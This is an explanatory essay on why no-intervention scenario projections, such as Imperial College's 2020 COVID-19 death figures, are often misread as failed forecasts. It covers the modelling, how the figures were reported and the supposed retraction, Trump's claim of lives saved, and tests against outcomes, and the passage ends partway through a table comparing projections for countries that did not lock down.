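# Misreading no-intervention scenario projections as failed predictions

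## What a no-intervention projection claims

A dentist tells a patient that a cracked tooth will not last the year without a repair. The patient gets a crown, and a year later the tooth is still there. The dentist's prediction did not fail, because it was only about what would happen if the tooth went unrepaired.

The dentist's warning is a small case of a no-intervention projection, which is a statement of what would happen if no one acted against a danger. Scientists and governments publish such figures for epidemics, climate change and other large dangers, mostly to help people decide what to do. Each figure applies only if no one acts, but people usually do respond, by government order or of their own accord, and the harm is often smaller than the published figure. Critics regularly count the difference as an error. Sometimes they are right, because a figure can also be wrong about what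 would have happened without a response. The best-known disputes, such as those over the Imperial College death figures for COVID-19 and the climate scenario RCP8.5, are about whether the figures were wrong or were misread, and the same question arises for published estimates of catastrophe from AI.

The disputes are hard to settle because no one can directly observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the condition held. The patient's one cracked tooth now has a crown, so there is no way to see how it would have fared without one.

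### Figures that resemble it

A forecast is a statement of what will happen given everything that could affect the outcome, including how people respond. A forecast of next winter's flu deaths, for example, has to allow for the vaccinations that people will get. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has long distinguished forecasts from projections. Its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes forecasts as the outcomes that seem most likely and attaches no likelihood to scenarios. According to the IPCC's 2022 *Glossary*, projections depend on assumptions "that may or may not be realised".

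British officials had trouble explaining the difference between modelling and forecasting during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Chapter 5*, the UK government's 2023 review of how epidemic modelling served the response, advises their successors that "Modelling is not forecasting" and adds that decision-makers, the press and the public all found the distinction difficult. It also includes a clear example of a no-intervention projection from autumn 2020, when the government's modelling advisers projected that daily hospital admissions in England could match or exceed those of the spring if neither policy nor behaviour changed.

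A reasonable worst case shows planners how bad an event could credibly get. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes it as the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes, and gives the example of a pandemic in which half the population falls ill. The government puts the chance of such a pandemic within five years at 5% to 25%, so it does not expect one in that time. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) likewise says that these scenarios are not predictions of the most likely outcome. A reasonable worst case assumes a severe danger and may still include a response, whereas a no-intervention projection removes the response and can make moderate assumptions about everything else. A no-intervention figure may therefore be higher or lower than the reasonable worst case for the same danger.

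In climate and energy modelling, the no-action case is usually called the baseline scenario. This can mean a scenario with no climate policy or one with no policy added after a stated date, and the ambiguity causes a good deal of trouble. The IPCC's *Glossary* (2014) describes baselines as "counterfactual constructions" that include policies already in force, legislated or planned, yet it also lists "no policy scenario" as a synonym. Grant et al. (2020) point out that much research on cutting emissions has used scenarios with no policy at all as the main comparison. The meaning can also change between versions of a single product. According to Climate Interactive's *How does the En-ROADS Baseline Scenario compare to future scenarios*, the 2022 baseline of En-ROADS, the group's climate simulator, followed a scenario with no climate policy. The group now compares the baseline with a newer set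 of scenarios, including one that keeps the policies in place around the end of 2019.

A current-policy scenario is one in which policies already in force continue and no new ones are added. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the standard example. The Current Policies Scenario in the IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) includes only energy policies that were firmly in place in August 2026. The previous year's edition led to 2.9°C of warming by 2100, according to Carbon Brief's news article *IEA*. Existing laws continue to have effects in such a scenario. The IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) gives the example of Japanese fuel-efficiency rules, under which new cars improve to about 4 litres per 100 km by 2030 and then stay there because no law yet requires more. A current-policy scenario therefore includes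 past policy responses and leaves out future ones, though the IEA's 2026 version also allows for some recent changes in consumer behaviour, such as purchases of electric cars and rooftop solar panels after that year's conflict in the Middle East.

### What counts as no intervention

The phrase "no intervention" has at least three meanings. It can mean that governments take no measures, though people may still choose to stay at home, wear masks or avoid crowds. It can mean that governments add no new measures to the ones they already have. Or it can mean that nobody changes their behaviour at all. Imperial College's Report 9 (March 2020) used this last, strictest meaning. Its condition was the "absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behavior", as reprinted in Healthcare Purchasing News' *COVID-19 predicted to infect 81% of US population*. Imperial's *Global impact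 of COVID-19* (2020) used nearly the same condition.

No-intervention projections for the same epidemic can differ by a factor of ten, depending on the model. *Saving lives during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Gatti and Retali, 2021) uses two models to estimate how many people would have died in Switzerland during the first wave of 2020 without any government policy. In the simpler model, people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered and keep meeting each other at a constant rate however many are dying. It gives about 127,000 deaths, including 62,000 because hospitals would have run out of room. In the fuller model, people cut their contacts as deaths rise in their own age group, and also out of concern for others. It gives about 13,000 deaths, including 1,500 for lack of intensive-care beds. Both are valid projections of what would have happened without government intervention. Behaviour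 explains only part of the gap, because the fuller model also includes seasonal changes in how readily the virus spreads.

Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, looked at the effect of behaviour on its own. They fitted several models to COVID-19 deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia between March and July 2020. In the plainest model the transmission rate is a constant, β₀. In one of the alternatives it falls as deaths rise:

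β(t) = β₀ × e^(−ζ × δI(t))

Here δI(t) is the rate at which people are dying at time t, and ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the population reacts. Setting ζ to zero brings back the constant rate. The models with a reaction fitted the deaths better in at least 18 of the 20 places. The constant-rate model gave larger epidemics but lower values for the basic reproduction number, the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. Pant and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed reproduction number, leaving out the reaction makes the final epidemic larger. This is because, if nobody changes their habits, the epidemic can slow down only by running short of people to infect.

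This result is hard to use against no-intervention figures because US states also issued stay-at-home orders in spring 2020, and ζ captures any fall in contacts that accompanies deaths, whether people stayed in from fear or because of the orders. The study is therefore good evidence that responses shrink epidemics, but much weaker evidence about what people would have done without orders. *Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change*, which covers 13 European countries over the same spring, separates voluntary changes from government closures. Closures lowered the growth rate of deaths by about 14 percentage points, and voluntary changes made before official guidelines lowered it by about 9. *Accounting for behavioral responses during a flu epidemic using home television viewing* contains a similar exercise for an earlier flu epidemic, in which setting the behavioural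 response to zero more than quadrupled projected cases by day 41.

The strict meaning therefore gives the scenario that is easiest to model and least likely to happen. This is a fair objection to how strict figures are used, but such a figure may still be a good answer to the question it was meant to address. The error is to subtract the actual deaths from it and credit the whole difference to a lockdown, because some people would have stayed at home anyway, and that would have prevented some of the deaths. Gatti and Retali make this point about their simpler model, and with their fuller one they estimate that the Swiss lockdown prevented a little over 11,200 deaths.

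### From a projection to a forecast

The relation between a projection and a forecast is a matter of simple probability. Read the vertical bar as "given":

P(harm) = P(harm | no response) × P(no response) + P(harm | response) × P(response)

The left-hand side of the equation is the forecast, and the no-intervention projection is only the first factor on the right. To get the forecast from the projection, a person also needs to know how likely a response is and how well it would work.

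Suppose a danger has a 0.8 chance of causing serious harm if nobody responds and a 0.1 chance if people do, and the chance that people respond is 0.9. The chance of no response is then 0.1, so the forecast is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17. The same person can consistently give a no-intervention projection of 80% and a forecast of 17%, because only the forecast accounts for the chance of a response.

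Two people can also agree about the danger and still give very different forecasts. If one of them puts the chance of a response at 0.5 instead of 0.9, the forecast rises from 0.17 to 0.45. If the chance of a response stays at 0.9 but the response is likely to be weak, leaving a 0.6 probability of harm, the forecast is 0.62. Publishing the projection can also change the forecast. If the warning frightens people enough to raise the chance of a response from 0.5 to 0.9, the forecast drops from 0.45 to 0.17, while the projection stays at 0.8. The same arithmetic works for deaths or degrees of warming, with expected amounts in place of probabilities.

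Scoring a forecast means comparing the stated probability or quantity with what happened. A common measure for probabilities is the Brier score, which is the squared error (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose people respond and no harm follows. A critic who scores the 0.8 as a forecast gets 0.8² = 0.64, far worse than the score for always saying 0.5. The actual forecast, 0.17, gets 0.17² ≈ 0.03, which is very good. The 0.8 can't be scored, because it was conditional on nobody responding. Bookmakers handle the same problem by refunding bets on a horse that never started.

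The same mistake can also make a projection look better than it should. If harm had occurred despite the response, the same critic would have given the 0.8 an excellent score of 0.04, which would have been as undeserved as the 0.64. One good score also doesn't establish that 0.17 was the right forecast. A forecast of 0.01 would have scored even better, and it takes many events to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

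### Misread, wrong and untested

A no-intervention projection can be misread, wrong or untested. These verdicts are more useful than "it failed" and "it was right", which people who argue about such figures tend to treat as the only options. A projection is misread when someone drops the condition that nobody responds and treats it as a forecast. It is wrong when the harm without any response would have been clearly different from the stated figure. It is untested when the condition never held, because the outcome alone then cannot show whether the claim was true.

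More than one of these can apply to the same figure. Suppose the dentist's patient complains a year later that the warning was nonsense because the tooth is fine. The patient has misread the warning. But if the dentist had been looking at another patient's X-ray, and the tooth never had a crack, the warning was also wrong. The patient then reached a true conclusion by a bad argument, and pointing out the bad argument doesn't make the warning correct.

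"The condition never held" is a very convenient defence of a no-intervention projection. If a modeller answers every criticism by saying that people responded, no evidence can count against the projection, and critics are right to object. The projection is not correct just because it is untested. People can still check its inputs or look for places where the condition nearly held, much as a dentist can use an X-ray to judge what would have happened to a treated tooth without treatment. A projection that gives harm a probability of 0.8 also allows a one-in-five chance that the harm will not occur even if nobody intervenes.

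Misreading a no-intervention projection as a failed prediction is closely related to the preparedness paradox, the tendency to judge a danger small because preparation kept the damage small. General Omar Bradley used the phrase in 1949 for a military dilemma in which a country can bankrupt itself paying for defences it still needs. The present sense became common during the COVID-19 pandemic. A standard example is the year 2000 problem. Programmers repaired software that stored years as two digits, and some people afterwards called the effort an overreaction. The paradox explains why a successful repair can look like a waste of money, but it doesn't show that the repair was necessary, since New Year would also have been quiet if the fault had never been serious.

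## The Imperial College COVID-19 figures and how they were reported

Imperial College London published a widely disputed no-intervention projection on 16 March 2020. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020) projected that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody acted to control it. Both countries then took extensive measures against it. Ten days after the report, American news sites were reporting that Neil Ferguson, the epidemiologist who led the team, had retracted the British figure, and by the end of the year it regularly appeared on lists of his mistakes. Meanwhile, President Trump was citing the American figure as proof that he had saved two million lives.

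### Where half a million deaths came from

The team adapted a computer simulation that Ferguson and others had built to plan for pandemic flu. It is an individual-based model, which follows simulated people one by one instead of treating the population as a single pool. Each person lives in a household, may go to a school or workplace of realistic size, and meets people at random in the wider community, more often nearby than far away. The team set the model so that about a third of infections happened at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere. In the model, the average gap between catching the virus and passing it on was 6.5 days.

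The projected number of deaths depends largely on two inputs: the basic reproduction number, R₀, and the infection fatality ratio, which is the share of infected people who die. The team set R₀ at 2.4, based on how fast the epidemic had grown in Wuhan. They put the infection fatality ratio at 0.9%, using Chinese data adjusted to the ages of the British population. The ratio ranged from 0.002% for children under ten to 9.3% for people aged 80 and over.

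With these inputs, 81% of people caught the virus. That may look too high, because an epidemic stops growing once about 58% of people are immune (1 − 1/2.4), when each case infects fewer than one other person. But a great many people are infectious at that moment, and they go on infecting others while the epidemic dies down. If everybody mixes at random and nobody changes their habits, the final share of people infected, z, solves a standard equation:

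z = 1 − e^(−R₀ × z)

In a simple epidemic model with an R₀ of 2.4 and no interventions, about 88% of people are eventually infected. Imperial's figure is a little lower, probably because people in its simulation keep meeting the same relatives and colleagues, some of whom have already had the virus.

The deaths then follow by multiplication. Great Britain had about 65 million people, so a rough estimate is:

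65,000,000 × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000

The simulation, which applies a separate fatality rate to each age group, projected 510,000 deaths. The same arithmetic for 330 million Americans gives 2.4 million deaths. The simulation projected slightly fewer, 2.2 million, as one would expect for a younger population.

Simple arithmetic gives a number of this size without a simulation. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, his evidence to the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, Ferguson (2023) recalled a BBC radio interview on 12 February 2020 in which the interviewer calculated the death toll on air, using figures of up to 80% of people infected and 1% of them dying. Ferguson avoided stating the total because he feared sounding alarmist. His team later repeated the British calculation with a much simpler model and got almost the same result.

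The figure of 510,000 deaths was still quite uncertain, mostly because of the fatality ratio. The team's 95% credible interval for the ratio ran from 0.4% to 1.4%. Deaths are proportional to the ratio, so the interval implies about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths in Great Britain. Changing R₀ matters much less. Ferguson and colleagues got 410,000 deaths with an R₀ of 2.0 and 550,000 with 2.6. They published the interval for the ratio but not the range of deaths that follows from it, so the single figure looked more exact than it was. Ferguson has since conceded that they could have spelled out the proportional relationship.

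The team also projected that demand for critical care would peak at more than 30 times the supply in both countries, but their death figures did not include any extra deaths from hospitals being overwhelmed.

### What the policies would change

Most of Report 9 concerns two strategies governments could use. The first, mitigation, slows an epidemic without stopping it. The best mitigation policy the team found was for people with symptoms to isolate at home, for their households to quarantine, and for people over 70 to cut their contacts, with most of these measures lasting three months. This would halve deaths, but about 250,000 people in Great Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States would still die even if hospitals could treat every patient. That would not be possible, because patients would still need eight times as many critical care beds as hospitals could provide.

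Suppression aims to push the reproduction number below one, so that cases fall. It requires the whole population to cut contacts, on top of other measures, for much of the time until a vaccine arrives. The team simulated several versions over a two-year period. In each, the broadest restrictions began when the weekly number of new COVID-19 patients in intensive care passed a trigger, and ended when it had fallen far enough. The ranges below cover triggers from 60 to 400 patients a week.

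| R₀ | Deaths in Great Britain with no intervention | Isolation, household quarantine and general distancing | Isolation, school closures and general distancing | All four measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 44,000–47,000 | 6,400–30,000 | 5,600–26,000 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 61,000–68,000 | 9,700–39,000 | 6,900–31,000 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 85,000–98,000 | 12,000–53,000 | 8,700–39,000 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 110,000–120,000 | 20,000–71,000 | 12,000–48,000 |

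Using the same model of the same virus, the team projected between 5,600 and 550,000 deaths, and most of the difference came from the policy. Ferguson describes the main aim as teaching people the difference between mitigation and suppression. Some critics thought the unmitigated scenario was needlessly alarming. He replies that epidemic modellers routinely include one because they have no other way to measure the benefit of acting. This seems right, because readers who are told that a policy halves deaths need to know how many deaths were projected without it.

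### The condition and the word "predict"

The 510,000 figure assumes the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour", as set out at the start of the results section. This is a no-intervention scenario in the strict sense. The word "unlikely" is the team's own, and they wrote in the introduction that people would very probably change their behaviour without any government order.

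Anyone who read the whole report could hardly miss the no-intervention condition, but people who read only parts of it might. The summary contains neither the condition nor the figure of 510,000 deaths, only the statement that the best mitigation policy would probably still leave hundreds of thousands dead. In the results section, the condition appears in a sentence about when deaths would peak. The death toll comes five sentences later, on the next page, with the condition shortened to "in an unmitigated epidemic". When KFF Health News quoted that sentence in October 2020, it had to explain the condition in its own words first.

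The verb "predict" also causes trouble. The team wrote that in an unmitigated epidemic "we would predict approximately 510,000 deaths in GB". The "would" makes this a conditional prediction, which is fine to publish, but the team also used plain "predict" for many of its other scenarios. Ferguson complains that newspapers presented scenarios as predictions, sometimes by accident and often deliberately, and that a typical tactic was to take the highest number on a graph and drop the context. His complaint has merit, but it would be stronger if his own team had used "predict" only for forecasts.

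The team left out voluntary behaviour because, according to Ferguson, no one had a validated model of how people respond to an epidemic. An Imperial colleague, Steven Riley, tried to account for it that same month. In Riley's paper, frightened people cut their contacts enough to prolong the epidemic to as long as 18 months, and between 400,000 and 1.7 million people died. The toll could exceed 510,000 despite the extra caution because Riley assumed that infections would become four to five times as deadly once hospitals were overwhelmed. Ferguson thought that assumption was hard to defend in detail, and doubted that fear would prolong an epidemic by a year or more. Still, Riley's result is a reason not to assume that a more realistic version of the scenario would give a lower toll.

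Early coverage often stated the conditions attached to Imperial's figures. *UK starts social distancing after new model points to 260 000 potential deaths* (Mahase, 2020), a news story in the medical journal BMJ, led with the projected toll under the government's existing mitigation plan and identified it as such. A widely read social media thread about the American figure, by the historian Jeremy Young, began by asking what would happen if the country "did absolutely nothing". Young then raised the toll to 4 million on the grounds that almost nobody would get a ventilator, and went on to give a figure of 90 million deaths worldwide, but neither number came from Imperial. The Independent's *Coronavirus demand on intensive care units not set to overwhelm NHS* instead understated the toll of doing nothing. It described Ferguson's report as a warning of 250,000 deaths "if politicians did nothing",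 which combines the mitigation figure with the condition for the unmitigated one.

### The supposed retraction

On 25 March 2020, two days after the prime minister announced a national lockdown, Ferguson gave evidence by video to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, transcribed in *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks* (2020). When the chair asked for a projection of deaths, Ferguson answered that they would probably be "unlikely to exceed about 20,000" with what was effectively a lockdown, and could be substantially lower. He said the figure came from the 16 March report and was not a detailed projection from the latest data. He also said that the epidemic was growing faster in Europe than his team had expected, and that they were raising their estimate of R₀ from about 2.5 to 3 or a little more.

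David Adam covered the hearing for the magazine New Scientist the same day, reporting that UK deaths were "now unlikely to exceed 20,000" (reproduced by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, 2020). In the previous sentence he had mentioned the restrictions, but only as a reason for Ferguson's confidence that hospitals would cope. He attached no condition to the sentence about deaths, so a hurried reader could take "now" to mean that Ferguson had changed his mind.

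Many people took Imperial's lower figure for UK deaths as a correction of its earlier one. On 26 March Alex Berenson, a former New York Times reporter, called it "a remarkable turn" on Twitter. TheBlaze's *Scientist behind 'gold standard' model that predicted 500K deaths in UK* quoted his thread under a headline in which Ferguson "admits he was off". The Daily Wire's *Epidemiologist Behind Highly-Cited Coronavirus Model Drastically Downgrades Projection* first ran under a headline stating that he had admitted he was wrong. At the White House that evening, Deborah Birx, who coordinated the US response, told reporters that Imperial had "adjusted that number in the UK to 20,000", from half a million, and that officials were trying to understand the adjustment. The Washington Examiner (2020) posted the clip.

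Both news sites compared the two death projections even though they had reported that the higher one assumed no swift lockdown. TheBlaze wrote that 510,000 Britons could die if the country did not shut down swiftly. The Daily Wire also explained that the model had projected far fewer deaths under lockdown measures. Britain then locked down, Ferguson gave the lower figure, and the article presented this as a downgrade.

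The news about R₀ should also have made people suspicious of the story, because a more contagious virus kills more people in an unchecked epidemic. In Imperial's table, raising R₀ from 2.4 to 2.6 adds 40,000 deaths. TheBlaze nonetheless gave the higher infection rate as the reason for the lower toll. Berenson argued that if the virus spreads so easily, far more people must already have had it, so it must be less deadly than Ferguson had thought. This was a reasonable hypothesis in March 2020, and an Oxford group had just suggested that up to half the British population might already have been infected. But Ferguson had rejected it at the same hearing. His team had been analysing data from Italian villages where researchers swabbed every resident, and infection there was nowhere near that common.

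Berenson also objected that a lockdown takes two weeks or more to work and this one was two days old. Ferguson was projecting the toll he expected if the restrictions worked, not reporting their results, so they did not need to have taken effect yet.

Ferguson replied on 26 March that his estimate of the virus's lethality had not changed and that, without the restrictions, he still expected up to about 500,000 deaths. Adam told Truth or Fiction that the Daily Wire's reading of his article was "dangerous nonsense". Ferguson's group also published a new no-intervention figure of 40 million deaths worldwide on 26 March, as The Washington Times (2020) reported in a story about "doomsday predictions". Publishing a larger figure that day suggests that Ferguson was not retreating from such projections.

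Some of the clearest corrections came from outlets with little sympathy for lockdowns or big government. AIER, a free-market institute, explained that the 20,000 figure was "the same old estimate". The conservative magazine National Review (2020) traced the low figures to scenarios in which lockdowns are repeatedly lifted and reimposed. The Washington Examiner's correction, *Imperial College scientist says 500K coronavirus death projection in UK remains unchanged* (2020), has an accurate headline, but the story repeats the mistake by claiming that a new reading of the model "saw that estimate shrink".

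The reassuring estimate of 20,000 deaths was the figure that most deserved a challenge on 25 March, but critics mostly overlooked its weaknesses. With all four measures and an R₀ of 2.4, the table gives 13,000 deaths if the restrictions begin at 100 intensive-care patients a week and 24,000 if they begin at 200, so Ferguson's figure depended on an early start. According to Ferguson, the country had passed 400 a week, the highest trigger in the table, by 22 March. The new estimate of R₀ was also above the table's highest value. He later acknowledged that the suppression scenarios underestimated deaths in the first wave because Britain had acted later than in any of them.

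### The list of earlier figures

Ferguson resigned as a government adviser in May 2020 after breaking the lockdown rules, and criticism of his past work became much harsher. Spiked's *Why is anyone still listening to Neil Ferguson?* (2020) called the record of his modelling "atrocious" and recalled his "wild predictions" that up to 500,000 people in Britain could die, without mentioning that the figure assumed no intervention. It then cited researchers at Uppsala University, who had applied his model to Sweden and projected 90,000 deaths by the end of May if there was no lockdown. This was a better example because Sweden never had a full lockdown, so the condition came much closer to holding there than in Britain.

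Some coverage stated the figure's condition and still counted it as a failure. In a list of failings in the government's pandemic data, The Spectator put Report 9 first under the heading of overstated deaths, while stating accurately that the 500,000 applied "if no action was taken at all". The magazine added that some people thought the figure might have come true without a lockdown. It seems to have treated this as a side issue, but whether the figure was overstated depends entirely on what would have happened without intervention. In 2021 the Mail on Sunday wrote of a "catalogue of flawed predictions". The numbers also grew as people repeated them. A speaker at a London rally claimed that modellers had forecast tens of millions of deaths. According to Full Fact's *Trafalgar Square “Freedom Rally” speech littered with false claims*, there is no record of any such forecast.

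A widely shared graphic put the 500,000 projection alongside figures from Ferguson's earlier career. The Ferret, a Scottish investigative outlet, looked up each of them in its *Fact check* (2020).

The graphic listed 65,000 British deaths from swine flu as a prediction Ferguson made in 2009, when 457 people died. The UK government, using his modelling, had published the 65,000 figure as a reasonable worst case, not a forecast. But an official review of the response called publishing it "unhelpful", and Ferguson told a parliamentary committee in 2011 that it had not conveyed the likely risk clearly. Members of the public therefore had some reason to take it for a forecast.

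The figure of 200 million bird flu deaths came from a remark Ferguson made to the Guardian in 2005. He said that the 1918 flu had killed about 40 million people and that the world's population was now six times as large, so "you could scale it up to around 200 million people probably". This was a rough estimate for a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918, but people misread it as a forecast. No such pandemic happened, and the strain in question, H5N1, had killed 455 people worldwide when the Ferret checked. The estimate was also too high, because the world's population had grown a little less than fourfold since 1918, which would give about 150 million deaths.

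In 2002, Ferguson and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 50,000 more people would die of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the fatal brain illness that people can catch from cattle with BSE. Unlike a no-intervention projection, this was an estimate of what would happen. The Ferret counted 178 deaths since 1995, some of them from before the paper, so the later toll lies near the bottom of the range. Critics quoted the upper end as the prediction. The toll did fall within the range, but this is weak evidence that the estimate was good, because the top of the range was a thousand times the bottom.

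The graphic's last item was a supposed forecast of 150,000 deaths from foot-and-mouth disease. The Ferret found no record of such a forecast, and the disease rarely infects people.

The items on the list are too different from each other to form a forecasting record, good or bad. They do show that very large numbers attributed to Ferguson kept reaching the public, often with too little explanation. His later statement, in July 2021, that it was "almost inevitable" Britain would soon see 100,000 cases a day was a forecast, and it is fair to score it as one that failed. Ferguson lists it among his mistakes and calls it overconfident.

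The Ferret correctly rated the graphic false, but its explanation again confused the categories by concluding that the figures were upper limits and worst-case plans. The 510,000 figure was the team's central estimate for an unchecked epidemic, and a slightly higher R₀ gave 550,000. Calling it a worst case makes it sound more cautious than it was and wrongly suggests that it can't be tested. Critics can fairly ask whether the estimate was too high.

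### Two million lives saved

Ferguson's critics treated his figures as failed forecasts. President Trump, by contrast, wanted the American figure to be right, because the bigger the projected disaster, the more his government would have prevented.

On 24 March 2020 Trump was still comparing the virus to seasonal flu and hoping to reopen the country by Easter. Five days later he extended the federal distancing guidelines to the end of April. According to the White House (2020) transcript of that day's briefing, he asked what would have happened if the country had just ridden it out, and answered "potentially 2.2 million people if we did nothing". He said he had heard the number for the first time that day, though it had been public for almost two weeks. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Trump and the Coronavirus Death Projections*, Ferguson told the New York Times that his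 team had shared its projections with the White House about a week before publication.

At this stage Trump still included the condition, and repeated it several times. Birx, who had puzzled over Imperial's "adjustment" three days earlier, told the same briefing that models gave 1.6 to 2.2 million deaths "if we didn't mitigate". Trump then used the figure to set a standard for success. If the country could hold deaths to between 100,000 and 200,000, he said, "we all, together, have done a very good job". Almost any death toll would look good compared with 2.2 million. A better standard would have been the toll that a well-run response could achieve, which can't be inferred from the no-intervention figure.

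By the autumn, Trump was citing the projection without its no-intervention condition. On 15 October he told a televised town hall, "We saved 2 million people". A week later, according to the Commission on Presidential Debates transcript, he said in a presidential debate that 2.2 million people, "modeled out, were expected to die". The Imperial team had not expected that many deaths, and had called the no-intervention scenario unlikely in the same sentence that introduced it.

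In *Trump says he prevented 2 million COVID-19 deaths*, a PolitiFact fact check, Knight (2020) rated the town-hall claim mostly false, mainly because experts thought it unlikely that Americans would have taken no steps to protect themselves. Trump subtracted the roughly 200,000 deaths so far from 2.2 million and credited the federal government with the whole difference, including the effects of people's own caution and of state and local rules, many of which went further than the voluntary federal guidelines. The subtraction was also premature, because Imperial's 2.2 million covered a complete epidemic and the American one was far from over in October 2020.

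## Testing the Imperial College figures against what happened

Neither Britain nor the United States let the virus spread unchecked, so their death tolls don't show whether 510,000 and 2.2 million were good estimates. But the Imperial team also published projections that are easier to test. Some of the scenarios in Report 9 were fairly close to what Britain did, and a second report covered countries that never had a lockdown. Researchers can also check the inputs, such as how contagious and deadly the virus was.

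### The scenarios closest to British policy

The scenario with all four measures comes closest to what Britain did in spring 2020. With an R₀ of 2.4, the projection for that scenario is 8,700 to 39,000 deaths over two years. For the weakest suppression package, which leaves schools open, the projection is up to 98,000.

Many more people died than that. England alone had about 48,000 deaths by 1 July 2020, judging by figures in the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. This equals the highest toll in Report 9's table with all four measures in place, which covered all of Great Britain over two years. The "20,000" that Ferguson gave MPs was also far too low. It assumed a lockdown, and Britain had one, so it is fair to call it a failed prediction.

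The UK's official count passed 150,000 deaths in January 2022. By the end of that year, 212,247 death certificates had mentioned COVID-19, according to *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025), a critique of how British scientists and officials used statistics in the pandemic. Wood and colleagues prefer to count excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, and get about 95,000 after allowing for the ageing of the population. Even this low estimate is more than double the top of the four-measure range.

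The two-year total doesn't show that the four-measure scenario was wrong by the same factor, because Britain didn't follow that scenario for two years. The simulation triggers restrictions automatically and keeps distancing in force more than 70% of the time. Britain had no such rule, and it reopened its schools in September 2020. The simulated virus also never changes, whereas the real one produced more contagious variants. On the other hand, the scenario has no vaccine, and Britain began vaccinating people in December 2020. Comparing the table with the two-year total therefore ignores the scenario's conditions, as does treating the no-intervention projection as a failed prediction.

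The first wave is a better test, since it came before the variants and the vaccine. Britain's late start explains part of the gap. But its lockdown was stricter than anything in the table, where general distancing cuts contacts at work by only a quarter, so the toll should have been lower. One reason it wasn't is that the simulated epidemic began too late. Another is that the models left out infections caught in hospital, which Wood and colleagues report peaked at around 60% of serious cases in Scotland.

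Ferguson and colleagues were more accurate about what would happen next. They warned that infections would rebound once the measures ended. In their example, restrictions lift in September and infections peak again later in the year. British infections did rise again that autumn.

### Checking the inputs

In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020), Rice, Wynne and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh later tested the model itself by rerunning Report 9's scenarios with CovidSim, the version of the code that Imperial had released. With Imperial's inputs, they got essentially the same results. To match Britain's actual deaths, they needed an earlier start and an R₀ of 3.0 to 3.5, though they acknowledge that changing other inputs could have worked as well.

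Underestimating R₀ causes a much larger proportional error in the suppression scenarios than in the no-intervention figure. In Report 9's table, raising R₀ from 2.0 to 2.6 increases deaths by about a third with no intervention. With all four measures and the earliest trigger, it more than doubles them, from 5,600 to 12,000. Measures that just manage to shrink an epidemic at a low R₀ may fail at a higher one, whereas an unchecked epidemic reaches most people either way. In the standard equation for an epidemic's final size, raising R₀ from 2.4 to 3.5 increases the share infected only from 88% to 97%. On this point, the 510,000 figure was slightly too low.

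A rough calculation suggests that the fatality ratio of 0.9% was not too high for the first wave. Rice and colleagues note that random testing by June 2020 found antibodies in about 5% of people. In England, which has about 56 million people, that would mean 2.8 million infections, and 48,000 deaths would give a fatality ratio of 1.7%. The true ratio was probably lower, because antibody tests miss some infections and because the virus spread through care homes, where people were unusually likely to die. But even if twice as many people had been infected, the ratio would still be about 0.9%.

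Imperial's press office went too far in treating the Edinburgh study as a vindication. Scheuber and van Elsland wrote on the university's website that the study had confirmed the key projections, and quoted Graeme Ackland, who co-wrote it, calling the model "remarkably accurate". Rerunning a model can show that the code works as described, but not that an unchecked epidemic would have killed half a million people. The model's fit to the deaths does not prove much either once someone has adjusted the inputs. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous given the current state*, found that several sets of assumptions produce realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions but very different numbers of people infected.

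The most thorough study of the model's uncertainty is *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021). Edeling and colleagues narrowed CovidSim's 940 inputs down to 19 important ones, gave each a plausible range instead of a single value, and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two four-measure scenarios. In the stricter scenario, for which Report 9 gives 8,700 deaths, the average was nearly 19,000, and a few results were five or six times Imperial's figure. The relative spread in the results was about three times the spread in the inputs in the stricter scenario, and about twice in the looser one. Actual deaths were still well above most of the results in both scenarios.

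These findings are a good argument against publishing single numbers for suppression policies. In the looser scenario, one run with Imperial's inputs reaches 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but Edeling and colleagues show that the same policy could plausibly lead to that toll in under 200. Their factor of three doesn't carry over to the 510,000 figure, however. Three inputs explained at least half of the variation in deaths, and two of them, how much distancing cuts contacts and how soon people with symptoms isolate, have no effect in a scenario where nobody distances or isolates.

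### Countries that never locked down

Critics have better evidence from abroad. Imperial's global report of 26 March 2020 came with a spreadsheet of projections for individual countries. *The Failure of Imperial College Modeling Is Far Worse than We Knew*, by the economic historian Phillip Magness in The Daily Economy, compares some of these projections with the death counts a year later. The table gives his figures, for an R₀ of 2.4, alongside each country's main measures against the virus.

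| Country | Projected deaths, no intervention | Projected deaths, general distancing | Deaths by 26 March 2021 | Main responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 66,393 | 30,434 | 13,496 | Limits on gatherings, remote teaching for older pupils, advice to keep apart |
| Taiwan | 179,828 | 93,712 | 10 | Border controls, quarantine, contact tracing |
| South Korea | 301,352 | 141,198 | 1,716 | Mass testing, contact tracing, quarantine |
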